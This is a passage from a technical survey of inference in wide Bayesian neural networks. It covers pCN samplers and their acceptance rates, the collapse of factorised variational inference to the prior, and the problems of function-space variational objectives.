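As the width grows, both kernels converge to $K$ and the acceptance probability goes to 1 for any fixed $\beta$. Pezzetti and colleagues proved this for every $\beta$ below 1. Setting $\beta = 1$ replaces all the weights with a fresh draw from the prior. In the ReLU example with target 3, a chain in equilibrium would still accept about 87% of these proposals at width 1,000 and 96% at width 10,000.

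The limit describes typical states, for which $\hat K$ is close to $K$, so it does not guarantee high acceptance from an unusual starting point. Repriorisation is also essential, because pCN on the original weights has to accept or reject using the full likelihood, which still varies strongly between typical prior draws in a wide network. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example of pCN on the original weights with acceptance rates of 0.48 for five layers and 0.27 for ten, even with a step size of 0.002.

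The acceptance probability does not depend on the transformed readout weights $z$, so one can run pCN on the hidden weights alone and then draw the readout weights from their exact posterior. Pezzetti and colleagues proved that the acceptance probability of this version also goes to 1.

They made the same claim for pCNL, a version of the sampler that adds the gradient of the log-likelihood to the proposal. Their proof assumes that the gradient vanishes because the log-likelihood becomes constant, but a nearly constant function can still be steep. The gradient result of Hron and colleagues helps fill this gap but is not quite enough, because the acceptance formula multiplies the gradient by the weights, and the length of the weight vector grows with the width.

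### Measurements at larger widths

Pezzetti and colleagues compared pCN, pCNL and Langevin Monte Carlo, all with repriorisation, on 256 CIFAR-10 images. Their networks had one hidden layer of 512 to 8,192 units, and every chain ran for a million steps. The acceptance rate of pCN rose steadily with width at each of the step sizes 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. The rate for pCNL generally rose too, while the rate for Langevin Monte Carlo tended to fall.

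At the two larger step sizes, the effective sample size followed the same pattern. It was very low at $\beta = 0.01$, where pCN accepts nearly all proposals but the chain barely moves. Even if pCN accepts every proposal, it needs about 98 steps to produce one effectively independent sample of a weight at $\beta = 0.2$, 400 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 40,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. A million steps at the smallest step size therefore yield about 25 independent samples. Benefiting fully from a high acceptance rate requires increasing $\beta$ as the network widens, but the experiments kept it fixed.

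Pezzetti and colleagues recommend pCN for very wide networks, because it performs about as well as pCNL there and needs no gradients. In narrower networks it does much worse than pCNL. The $\hat R$ diagnostic supports this, as it improved with width for pCN, worsened for Langevin Monte Carlo and stayed close to 1 for pCNL at every width.

The comparison is less informative about Langevin Monte Carlo, because all the samplers had to use the same step sizes. Roberts and Rosenthal showed in 1998 that, for a Gaussian target, the Langevin step size needs to shrink only like $d^{-1/6}$. Going from 512 to 8,192 units therefore means dividing the step size by about 1.6, which would reduce a tuned sampler's efficiency only a little. When Hron and colleagues tuned the step size at each width, the efficiency of Langevin Monte Carlo with repriorisation increased with width.

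### How quickly the chain mixes

One can use a chain's spectral gap to judge how many steps it needs, which an acceptance probability near 1 does not show. If the gap is $g$, correlations between states $k$ steps apart shrink at least about as fast as $(1-g)^k$. *Spectral gaps for a Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in infinite dimensions* (Hairer, Stuart and Vollmer, 2011) gives conditions under which the gap of pCN stays above a positive constant as the dimension grows, unlike that of a random walk. Pezzetti and colleagues expect this result to apply to wide networks, since its main assumption is roughly that the acceptance probability has a positive lower bound, but they leave the proof to future work.

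Kim and Rao (2026) relaxed the conditions in *Spectral Gap Inheritance for Metropolis–Hastings with Reversible Proposals*. They proved that pCN has a dimension-independent spectral gap when the target's density relative to the Gaussian is bounded above, even if that density comes arbitrarily close to zero. This condition holds after repriorisation because $m(\hat K)$ never exceeds $(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2}$.

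But Kim and Rao also assume quasiconvexity, which normally means that the states with a relative density above any given level form a convex set. Neural networks can violate this. In a network with one layer of tanh units and no biases, reversing the sign of all the input weights leaves $\hat K$ unchanged. Halfway between the two settings, all the input weights are zero, so $\hat K = 0$. If the targets are large, they can be much less likely at this midpoint than at either setting, so the states with high relative density need not form a convex set.

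At $\beta = 1$, every proposal is a fresh draw from the prior, and the spectral gap is at least the prior average of $m(\hat K)$ divided by the maximum of $m(\hat K)$. This bound does not require convexity. In the ReLU example, the ratio tends to 0.08 as the width grows, so the chain's distribution becomes nearly independent of its starting point within a few dozen steps. With hundreds of precise observations, however, the ratio can be too small for the bound to be useful, for the same reason that rejection sampling becomes impractical.

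Another approach changes the prior instead of the coordinates. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses priors under which the squares of all the weights have a finite sum even at infinite width, and samples the posterior with pCNL. An infinite list of weights is then a point in the space that the sampler explores, unlike an infinite list of independent standard Gaussians. This changes the model, because the prior variances must shrink along the list of weights to keep the sum finite. The units are therefore no longer interchangeable, and the usual argument for a Gaussian process limit does not apply.

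## Factorised approximations in wide networks

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It searches a family of simple distributions over the weights for the one closest to the weight posterior. The most common family treats all the weights as independent. In a wide network, such an approximation can match the exact posterior of nearly every individual weight and still make the same predictions as the prior.

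### The objective

Let $Q$ be any distribution over the weights, $P$ the prior, $P_{\theta \mid D}$ the posterior and $\ell$ the likelihood. Bayes' rule gives the identity

$$\log p(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb E_Q\big[\log \ell(f_\theta(X))\big] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{\theta \mid D}).$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $Q$, so maximising the ELBO (evidence lower bound) minimises the divergence from $Q$ to the posterior. The first term of the ELBO is large when networks drawn from $Q$ fit the data, and the second keeps $Q$ close to the prior. Neither term requires the posterior's normalising constant.

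Factorised variational inference lets $Q$ be a product of independent Gaussians, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $s_i^2$ for weight $i$. Most papers call it mean-field variational inference, but it is unrelated to mean-field scaling. In the NTK parametrisation, its divergence from the prior is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac12\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2 + s_i^2 - 1 - \log s_i^2\big).$$

A million weights need two million numbers, whereas a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would need about $5 \times 10^{11}$.

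### The linear example

The earlier linear model has $n$ weights $w_i \sim \mathcal N(0, 1/n)$, and its output at the one training point is their sum. With a target of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the exact posterior of the output is $\mathcal N(\frac12,\frac12)$.

When the posterior is Gaussian, the best factorised approximation has the same mean, and the variance of each weight is one over the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. Here the inverse covariance matrix is $nI + \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, with diagonal entries $n+1$. Each weight therefore has mean $1/(2n)$ and variance $1/(n+1)$, and the output has

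$$\text{mean } \frac12, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The mean is correct. The variance is correct with one weight, but it is 0.91 with ten weights and 0.9999 with 10,000, approaching the prior variance of 1 instead of the true $\frac12$. The approximation gets each weight's distribution almost exactly right but leaves out the correlations between weights.

Independent weights can give the right output distribution. If we halve the prior variance of every weight and keep the means at $1/(2n)$, the sum has exactly the distribution $\mathcal N(\frac12,\frac12)$. But halving each variance adds 0.097 nats per weight to the KL term, or 966 nats for 10,000 weights, while the expected log-likelihood improves by only 0.25 nats. The exact posterior's KL divergence from the prior is 0.22 nats.

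Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that this happens generally in Bayesian linear regression when the prior gives every weight the same variance. The factorised approximation's predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never smaller than the exact one. The common warning that factorised variational inference underestimates uncertainty still holds for the weights, and for predictions when test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. Odgers and colleagues also showed that the ratio of approximate to exact variance averages exactly 1 over the eigenvectors of the posterior covariance. In the example, the ratio is nearly 2 in the data direction and slightly below 1 in each of the other $n-1$ directions.

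### Why networks also lose the mean

In the linear model, moving the output's mean to $\frac12$ adds only $\frac18$ nat to the KL term, whatever $n$ is. In a network the hidden weights are random too, and the approximation makes them independent of the readout weights. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that the mean can then revert to the prior's as well. Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian noise of fixed variance and a Lipschitz nonlinearity that is odd, meaning $\phi(-u) = -\phi(u)$, such as tanh. As width grows, the predictions of the best factorised approximation converge weakly to those of the NNGP prior, except that the output bias can still learn a constant.

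The proof has three steps. For one hidden layer of $H$ units, they go as follows.

**The mean is small if the KL term is small.** Since $Q$ makes the readout weight $v_j$ independent of the hidden unit $h_j(x)$,

$$\mathbb E_Q[f(x)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt H}\sum_{j=1}^H \mathbb E_Q[v_j]\,\mathbb E_Q[h_j(x)].$$

If a unit's incoming weights and bias have mean zero, the unit's average output is zero because $\phi$ is odd. Shifting the output's mean therefore requires nonzero means in both layers. The squares of all the means add up to at most twice the KL term, so if the slope of $\phi$ is at most 1,

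$$\big|\mathbb E_Q[f(x)]\big| \le \sqrt{1 + \frac{\|x\|^2}{d^0}}\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{\sqrt H}.$$

The paper includes an extra factor of $\frac23$ in this bound because of an algebra error. The factor is wrong, since a network with linear hidden units can attain the bound without it, but removing it does not affect the theorem. A longer argument bounds the change in the output's second moment, also with a factor of $1/\sqrt H$.

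**The KL term stays bounded.** The best approximation has an ELBO at least as high as that of the prior, whose KL term is zero. Rearranging this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\|\,P) \le \mathbb E_{Q^*}[\log\ell] - \mathbb E_P[\log\ell] \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(y_i^2 + K(x_i,x_i)\big).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the width. Together with the first step, this means the predictive mean goes to zero at least as fast as $1/\sqrt H$.

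**The KL term goes to zero.** A Gaussian log-likelihood is quadratic in the outputs, so its average depends only on their means and second moments at the training inputs. Both converge to their prior values, so the difference between the two averages above goes to zero, and so does $\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\|\,P)$. The divergence between the corresponding distributions over functions is no larger, so it also goes to zero.

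The joint approximation over all the weights therefore returns to the prior, whereas the exact weight posterior stays a positive distance from it. The first step also shows how quickly the KL term needed to fit the data becomes too large. Moving the mean output from 0 to 1 at an input with $\|x\|^2 = d^0$ requires at least 71 nats at width 10,000 and 707 nats at width one million.

For logistic and Student-t likelihoods, the first two steps still show that the predictive mean and variance converge to those of the prior. Coker and colleagues conjecture that the whole predictive distribution also converges to that of the prior.

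### Experiments and the size of the bounds

Coker and colleagues first trained networks with one hidden layer on two points, $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, with a noise variance of 0.025. Above a width of about 1,000, the predictive mean stayed within about 0.01 of zero across $[-1, 1]$, while the exact infinite-width posterior fitted both points. They also trained tanh networks on two real datasets about concrete, with 103 and 1,030 samples. As the width grew, the predictions moved towards the prior mean and the test error rose.

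The theorem concerns the best possible approximation, so its conclusion does not depend on poor optimisation, which could produce similar results. An earlier version of the work, Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021), *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, also reports that other initialisations, including weights already trained to fit the data, made little difference. In those experiments, the predictive variance approached the prior's variance more slowly than the mean approached the prior's mean, and the variance was still far from the prior's at widths up to 32,000.

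The bounds are much too loose to predict this. For the two-point dataset and tanh units, the first two steps guarantee only that the mean at the training inputs is below about 2.7 at width 1,000. Guaranteeing a mean below 0.01 would require about 74 million units.

The bounds also weaken with more data. The KL term can grow in proportion to the number of training points $N$. With $L$ hidden layers, the bound on the mean is of order $N^{(L+1)/2}/\sqrt H$, so it goes to zero only if the width $H$ grows faster than $N^{L+1}$. With 100 training points, the width has to be well above 10,000 for one hidden layer and well above $10^8$ for three. Coker and colleagues give the same condition for the variance, but the second-moment bound in their main text is of order $N^{L+1}/\sqrt H$, which would require the width to grow faster than $N^{2(L+1)}$.

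Real networks may not need more width as they get deeper. With linear units and a fixed KL term, the largest possible shift in the mean shrinks like $H^{-L/2}$, so it shrinks faster with width in deeper networks. How depth affects the best approximation in nonlinear networks is an open problem.

### ReLU networks

The theorem fails without the oddness condition. A ReLU unit has a positive average output under the prior. With one input and a bias, this average is

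$$m(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1+x^2}{2\pi}}.$$

Giving every readout weight the mean $c/\sqrt H$ shifts the prediction by $c\,m(x)$ and adds $c^2/2$ nats to the KL term, whatever the width.

Coker and colleagues used this to construct a counterexample with inputs 0 and 1, targets 8.24 and 11.66, and noise variance 0.0023. The targets are about 20.7 times $m(0)$ and $m(1)$, so fitting them adds about 213 nats to the KL term. The best constant prediction misses each target by 1.71, which lowers the log-likelihood by about 1,250 nats. A ReLU network with about four million units fitted these points, while a network of the same width with error-function activations reverted to the prior.

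However, with one hidden layer, the predictive mean can still only approach a multiple of $m(x)$ plus a constant. The bound on the KL term doesn't need an odd nonlinearity, and with a bounded KL term the units' average outputs can't move far enough from $m(x)$ to matter in the limit. Since $m(-1) = m(1)$, the mean cannot fit the original two-point dataset, and the wide ReLU network did end up close to the prior on that dataset. This restriction could also explain why wider ReLU networks fitted every dataset worse, although on some of them the predictions did not clearly approach the prior.

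*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) recommends ReLU over sigmoid units for wide factorised networks. The limit above suggests that using ReLU only partly solves the problem.

### Symmetries of the likelihood

*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) traces the collapse to the likelihood's symmetries. In the linear example, these are the $n-1$ directions that leave the sum of the weights unchanged. A lack of expressive power does not explain the collapse, because deep factorised networks can represent almost any predictive distribution.

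Kurle and colleagues write the approximate posterior as the prior times a simple Gaussian approximation of the likelihood, then average that approximation over all the changes to the weights that leave the true likelihood unchanged. In the linear example, this averaging turns the approximate posterior with independent weights and halved variances into the exact posterior. Both distributions give the same predictions, but their ELBOs differ by the divergence between them, which Kurle and colleagues call the invariance gap. For 10,000 weights, the KL term of the independent approximation is 965.9 nats and the gap is 965.6 nats. Subtracting the gap leaves 0.22 nats, the same KL term as for the exact posterior.

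The gap is zero when the approximation equals the prior, so maximising the ordinary ELBO pulls the approximation towards the prior. Correcting the ELBO for the gap gives the exact posterior in the linear model.

Networks have the same kind of symmetry in every layer. If a hidden layer has 1,000 units and there are 100 training points, the incoming weights of each unit in the next layer can move in at least 900 directions without changing that unit's value at any training input. Kurle and colleagues sketched a layer-by-layer correction but had not found an efficient way to compute the gap for such networks.

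Permuting the hidden units creates a different problem, because it produces equivalent peaks in the posterior and a single Gaussian can settle between them. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) found that this happened in a test with two Gaussian peaks when the peaks were less than about five standard deviations apart. Settling on one peak would be harmless, but a network halfway between two equivalent networks can compute a different and much worse function.

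They also proved that the distance from any weight setting to its nearest equivalent copy, divided by the length of the weight vector, goes to zero as a network with one hidden layer widens. This suggests that the problem gets worse in wider networks but doesn't prove it, because the problem depends on the distance relative to the width of the peaks.

Their remedy averages the approximation over all permutations. This leaves the distribution over functions unchanged for given means and variances, but it changes the KL term and therefore which means and variances training selects. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 95.43% to 95.55% with 30 hidden units and by less in smaller networks. Permutations may therefore account for only a small part of the underfitting, although these networks were narrow.

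### Changing the objective

A common fix is to multiply the KL term by a factor below 1. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) worked out how small this factor should be for networks with one hidden layer and mean-field scaling in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*. Without the factor, the factorised approximation converges to the prior, even with ReLU units or a classification likelihood. We learn little about factorisation itself from this result, because the exact posterior also converges to the prior's limit under mean-field scaling with a fixed likelihood.

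Huix and colleagues showed that the log-likelihood and KL terms of the objective balance if the KL term is multiplied by a factor proportional to the number of training points divided by the width. For a fixed dataset, this is equivalent to strengthening the log-likelihood in proportion to the width. But the scaled KL term also grows with the dataset, so the approximation does not become more certain as data accumulate. They warn against interpreting the approximation's spread as ordinary Bayesian uncertainty.

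Odgers and colleagues instead lower the temperature $T$, which in a Gaussian model multiplies every variance by $T$ and leaves the mean unchanged. In the linear example, $T = (n+1)/(2n)$ gives the exact variance at the training input but also nearly halves the variance of $w_1 - w_2$, which the data don't inform. No single temperature is right for every input. In their regression tests with 500 basis functions, the best temperature was below 1 for test points similar to the training data and higher, often above 1, for points unlike them.

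Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, drop the KL term and use gradient descent, starting from the prior, to minimise the average training loss. They proved that in linear regression with more weights than data points, this converges to the distribution closest to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance among those with zero training loss. Some uncertainty therefore remains in this setting, even though a single set of weights that fits the data perfectly would also minimise the loss.

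In the linear example, if the Gaussian can have any covariance matrix, this distribution is exactly the posterior for noiseless data. Its weights must be correlated, because independent weights can reach zero loss only if all their variances are zero. Wenger and colleagues therefore use correlated Gaussians, usually with a low-rank covariance matrix to save memory. For deep networks, they report experiments but do not prove an equivalent theorem.

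Without a KL term, the optimiser's settings matter more. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (Marusic, Wenger and colleagues, 2026) covers the sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature. Ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ tends to settle near a sharpness of $2/\eta$. Averaging each step over $M$ random weight samples lowers this value to roughly $\frac{2}{\eta}\big/\left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)$, so a single sample halves it. Flatter solutions often generalise better, but the learning rate and the number of samples are not part of the Bayesian model, so the trained distribution over weights is harder to interpret as a posterior.

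### Restoring the correlations

A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would be exact in the linear example. But *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* reports that in wide networks this approximation takes at least a hundred times as long to run as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that targets the exact posterior.

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each weight matrix as a product $AB^\top$ of two thin matrices with independent Gaussian entries, so weights that share entries of $A$ or $B$ are dependent. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 10 then needs 40,000 means and variances instead of two million. But this factorisation changes the model, because an ordinary Gaussian prior assigns probability zero to matrices of such low rank.

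One can also keep the independence assumption and change the coordinates. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) add a rotation to the factorised family so that it can cover several separate peaks (*Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*). In the linear example, rotating the coordinates so that one axis lies along the data direction makes the posterior factorise exactly.

For a nonlinear network with Gaussian noise, repriorisation changes coordinates so that the posterior approaches a standard Gaussian, which is factorised, as width grows. This convergence holds in the KL divergence that variational inference minimises, so the best factorised approximation in these coordinates converges to the exact posterior, whereas in the original coordinates it can converge to the prior.

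## Objectives stated directly over functions

Factorised variational inference can add hundreds of nats to its objective for changes in the weights that don't affect the predictions. If only the function matters, one could compare distributions over functions instead. The objective is still the ELBO, $\mathbb E_Q[\log \ell(f(X))] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, but the approximation $Q$ and the prior $P$ are now distributions over functions. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) shows that the best $Q$ among all distributions is the exact function posterior, whose density relative to the prior is $\ell(f(X))/Z$. If the likelihood never exceeds $M$, the posterior's KL divergence from the prior is at most $\log(M/Z)$, so the objective is finite at the exact posterior. It is not guaranteed to be finite when $Q$ is restricted to distributions that a finite network can produce.

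### The divergence between two random functions

The usual formula for the KL divergence compares two densities, and a density is probability per unit of volume. Infinite-dimensional function spaces have no counterpart of ordinary volume. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by proving that

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sup_{A}\ \mathrm{KL}(Q_A\,\|\,P_A),$$

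where $A$ ranges over all finite sets of inputs and $Q_A$ is the distribution of the function's values on $A$. Adding an input to $A$ never lowers the divergence.

Sun and colleagues used the formula to train networks against an adversary that looks for the inputs where $Q$ and the prior differ most, but the networks generalised poorly. They attributed this to the adversary picking inputs near the training data, where the two distributions differ most, which left nothing to pull the network towards the prior elsewhere. They therefore replaced the supremum with an average over random sets containing both training inputs and random points from the region where one wants predictions.

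The outputs of a nonlinear network have no known density, even on a finite set of inputs, so Sun and colleagues used the spectral Stein gradient estimator to estimate the gradient of the log density from samples.

Computing the divergence on a finite set of inputs $A$ generally underestimates it, so the objective can exceed $\log p(Y)$. The objective is still a lower bound on $\log p(Y)$ if $A$ contains every training input. In practice, each training step uses only a small batch of those inputs, and Sun and colleagues suggest giving the divergence extra weight to compensate.

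Sun and colleagues illustrated the method on 20 points from the function $x^3$. The predictions of larger networks stayed consistent as their size changed, whereas those from factorised inference over weights changed drastically. They also warned that the true divergence may be infinite, for instance if the prior gives probability zero to the functions the network can represent.

### Why the divergence is infinite

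Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that this happens whenever a finite network is compared with a non-degenerate Gaussian process, meaning one whose kernel matrix is invertible on some arbitrarily large sets of inputs.

The simplest case is a model with one weight, $f(x) = wx$. Its values at the inputs 1 and 2 are $w$ and $2w$, so the pair always lies on one line in the plane. The model gives this line probability 1, but a Gaussian process with an invertible kernel matrix at these inputs has a density on the plane and so gives the line probability zero. Each distribution puts all its probability where the other has none, so the divergence is infinite in both directions.

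For a network with $k$ weights, $k+1$ inputs are enough. As the weights vary, the $k+1$ outputs trace out a set of dimension at most $k$, which has zero volume in $k+1$ dimensions. This step requires each output to be a locally Lipschitz function of the weights, which rules out functions that map a line onto a solid square. Networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid units meet this requirement at any depth. The earlier network has 151 parameters, so 152 inputs are enough.

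The proof does not depend on the distribution of the weights, so the objective is minus infinity for every setting of $Q$ and cannot be used to choose between settings. Other $f$-divergences, including total variation distance, fail in the same way because they take their maximum value for every such pair of distributions.

Using a second network as the prior does not always help. On a line of inputs, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $k$ units computes a piecewise linear function, and each unit adds one kink. If the weights have a density, then with probability 1 no kinks coincide or vanish, so the function has exactly $k$ kinks. Functions from a network with 50 units therefore have a different number of kinks from those with 51, and the divergence between the two distributions over functions is infinite. Burt and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for most pairs of different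 architectures.

### Why wide networks still converge

An infinite divergence at every width is compatible with weak convergence to the Gaussian process. Brownian motion on $[0,1]$, the Gaussian process with kernel $\min(s,t)$, gives an example that we can calculate. We can write it as an infinite sum,

$$f(t) = \sum_{j=1}^\infty \sqrt{\lambda_j}\,\xi_j\,\phi_j(t), \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{1}{\pi^2(j-\frac12)^2}, \qquad \phi_j(t) = \sqrt2\,\sin\big((j-\tfrac12)\pi t\big),$$

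with independent standard Gaussians $\xi_j$. Keeping the first $k$ terms leaves a linear model with $k$ weights:

| Terms kept | Share of the average variance | KL divergence at $t=1$ | KL divergence over functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | $3\times10^{-5}$ | infinite |
| 200 | 99.9% | $3\times10^{-7}$ | infinite |
| 2,000 | 99.99% | $3\times10^{-9}$ | infinite |

At any fixed set of inputs, the divergence goes to zero as $k$ grows. But for any fixed $k$, it is infinite on every set of $k+1$ distinct positive inputs. Weak convergence only concerns fixed sets of inputs as the model grows, so it can hold even though the divergence over functions, which considers ever larger sets of inputs for a fixed model, is infinite for every $k$. Burt and colleagues also point out that models with finitely many weights can approximate Gaussian processes very well in practice, even though this divergence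 does not reflect it.

Celli and Peccati's bound on the total variation distance also holds for a fixed finite set of inputs. Over whole functions, that distance is 1 at every width.

### Networks with the same architecture

The divergence behaves much better if $Q$ and $P$ push two weight distributions through the same network. Passing two distributions through one function cannot make them easier to tell apart, so

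$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_f\,\|\,P_f) \le \mathrm{KL}(Q_\theta\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

The two sides are equal if each function comes from only one weight setting. If variational inference is well defined over weights, it is therefore also well defined over functions, where its lower bound on $\log p(Y)$ is at least as tight.

A network's symmetries show roughly how much tighter the bound over functions can be. Suppose $Q$ sits on one posterior peak of a network with 50 tanh units, and the roughly $3\times10^{79}$ equivalent copies of this peak don't overlap. Spreading $Q$ evenly over all the copies leaves the distribution over functions unchanged and lowers the divergence over weights by $\log(3\times10^{79})$, about 183 nats. The divergence over functions is therefore at least 183 nats below the single peak's divergence over weights.

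Removing this redundancy isn't always enough. In the earlier linear example with 10,000 weights, independent weights with halved variances give exactly the right output at the training input, but their divergence over weights is 966 nats. If the model accepts any list of 10,000 numbers as its input, each function comes from only one weight setting, so the divergence over functions is also 966 nats. At the training input alone, it is 0.22 nats. An objective over functions includes differences at every possible input, even inputs that will never occur, so the choice of inputs greatly affects the result.

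### A test with a known answer

A method can achieve good test accuracy without finding the posterior, because poor inference can happen to compensate for a poor model. Burt and colleagues therefore proposed Bayesian linear regression as a benchmark, since its exact posterior is available for comparison. When the features are linearly independent, weights and functions determine each other, so the divergence over weights equals the divergence over functions.

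Burt and colleagues tested three approximations: a fixed set of inputs, a new random set at each step as Sun and colleagues use, and random sets combined with the gradient estimator. In the first experiment, with 20 weights, 40 data points and sets of 10 inputs, the approximations tended to overfit. For the fixed set, they derived that the penalty constrains only combinations of weights that change the function at the chosen inputs, so 10 inputs leave at least 10 of the 20 directions in weight space free to fit the noise.

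The second experiment used three real datasets, 100 features and sets of 80 inputs. Random sets generally came closest to the exact posterior, and adding the gradient estimator made the approximation worse, by a wide margin on two datasets. Burt and colleagues left out the extra weight on the divergence that Sun and colleagues recommend, so the full method may overfit less than these tests suggest.

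Researchers have since tried to get around the problem, mainly by restricting the prior, replacing the divergence over functions, or moving the information about functions back into a prior over weights. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) still describes the divergence over functions as rarely available.

### Using one network for the prior and the approximation

*Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) notes that the divergence is finite only if the approximating family is compatible with the reference distribution. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, met this requirement by using the same network for both distributions, with a Gaussian prior on its weights. Markov chains on function spaces face a similar requirement, which pCN meets.

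The outputs still have no known density, so they replaced the network with a linear approximation around the mean weights $m$:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_m(x) + J_m(x)\,(\theta - m),$$

where $J_m(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the weights have covariance $S$, the outputs at a set of inputs $A$ are then Gaussian with mean $f_m(A)$ and covariance $J_m(A)\,S\,J_m(A)^\top$, and their KL divergence has a formula. In place of the supremum, Rudner and colleagues took the largest divergence over a few randomly drawn sets, called context sets. They acknowledge that this estimate is crude and biased. The linear approximation serves only to compute the divergence, and predictions come from the original network.

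The approximation also weakens the guarantee. Rudner and colleagues linearise the prior around its own mean and $Q$ around a different one, which generally gives two different linear maps. The divergence between the linearised distributions would usually be infinite again if it were evaluated on more inputs than there are weights. Context sets are much smaller than that, so the problem goes unnoticed.

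On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, they measured accuracy and how well the network's uncertainty separated clothes from handwritten digits. The separation score is the chance that a random digit gets a higher uncertainty than a random picture of clothes:

| Method | Accuracy | Separation from digits |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised inference over weights | 91.0% | 93.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 92.5% | 89.2% |
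| Over functions, plain one-colour context images | 93.1% | 96.2% |
| Over functions, Japanese characters as context | 93.5% | 99.8% |

The gain in accuracy is modest, and on CIFAR-10 a single network trained this way reached 93.6%, below the ensemble's 95.1%. The near-perfect separation in the last row depends on the context images. Training pulls the network towards a very uncertain prior on handwritten characters, and digits look much more like these than clothes do. The other methods didn't use these images. Context sets are therefore a useful way to specify where a network's predictions should be uncertain, but the comparison is weaker evidence of how well each method approximates a posterior.

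Rudner and colleagues' prior has to come from a distribution over weights, so they also give up the ability to specify smooth or periodic functions by choosing a kernel, which was one of the original attractions of working with functions.

### Replacing the divergence

Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, kept the Gaussian process prior and replaced the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance. They measure the distance between two functions by their average squared difference over the inputs. This requires random functions with a finite average square, which the kernel guarantees if

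$$\int K(x,x)\,d\rho(x) < \infty,$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the inputs. A Gaussian process then corresponds to a Gaussian distribution on the space of square-integrable functions, and the 2-Wasserstein distance between two such distributions is always finite. In the Brownian example, it is 0.071 with 20 terms and 0.0071 with 2,000, so it does register that the approximation improves.

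The drawback is that the best $Q$ is no longer the posterior, even if the family contains it. Suppose a single output has prior $\mathcal N(0,1)$, the noise variance is 1 and the target is 1. The exact posterior has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. With the squared 2-Wasserstein distance as the penalty, the best Gaussian has mean 0.33 and variance 0.44. The best $Q$ also depends on the units. If the output is a length in centimetres and we convert everything to millimetres, the best mean falls from 0.33 to 0.005 centimetres, because the squared distance grows by a factor of 100 while the likelihood stays the same. Standardising the targets or weighting the penalty can control this, but Bayes' rule does not determine how to do either.

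Wild and colleagues defend the change with generalised variational inference, a framework that treats the second term as a penalty on distance from the prior and allows other measures of distance. They argue that exact Bayesian updating is a less compelling goal because real priors and likelihoods are rarely correct. In their main method, the approximate posterior's mean is a neural network and its covariance comes from a kernel. The result combines a network's predictions with a Gaussian process's uncertainty, but it isn't a posterior over a network's weights.

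Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, stayed closer to the original objective. They use a linearised network with Gaussian weights, so $Q$ is a Gaussian process, although a degenerate one. They then add a small constant $\gamma$ to the variance of both processes in every direction. With $M$ random inputs, one can estimate the resulting divergence as

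$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(m_Q,\,K_Q + \gamma M I)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(m_P,\,K_P + \gamma M I)\big),$$

where $m_Q$, $m_P$, $K_Q$ and $K_P$ are the means and kernel matrices at these inputs. This amounts to adding the same independent noise to both functions. The noise gives $Q$ some probability in every direction, so the divergence is finite. The estimation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt M$, with a constant that depends on $\gamma$.

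The value of the divergence depends strongly on $\gamma$ when the prior is rough. For Brownian motion and its approximation with 20 terms, the exact regularised divergence is:

| $\gamma$ | Regularised divergence |
|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.001 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 3.5 |
| $10^{-10}$ | about 24,800 |

Any missing direction whose prior variance is well above $\gamma$ adds to the total, and a rough process has very many such directions. Cinquin and Bamler set $\gamma$ to $10^{-10}$ in their experiments, where the finite number of inputs keeps the estimate far smaller than this total. They found that smooth priors need few inputs and rough priors need more. So $\gamma$ prevents numerical errors and, together with the number of inputs, determines how finely the objective compares $Q$ with the prior.

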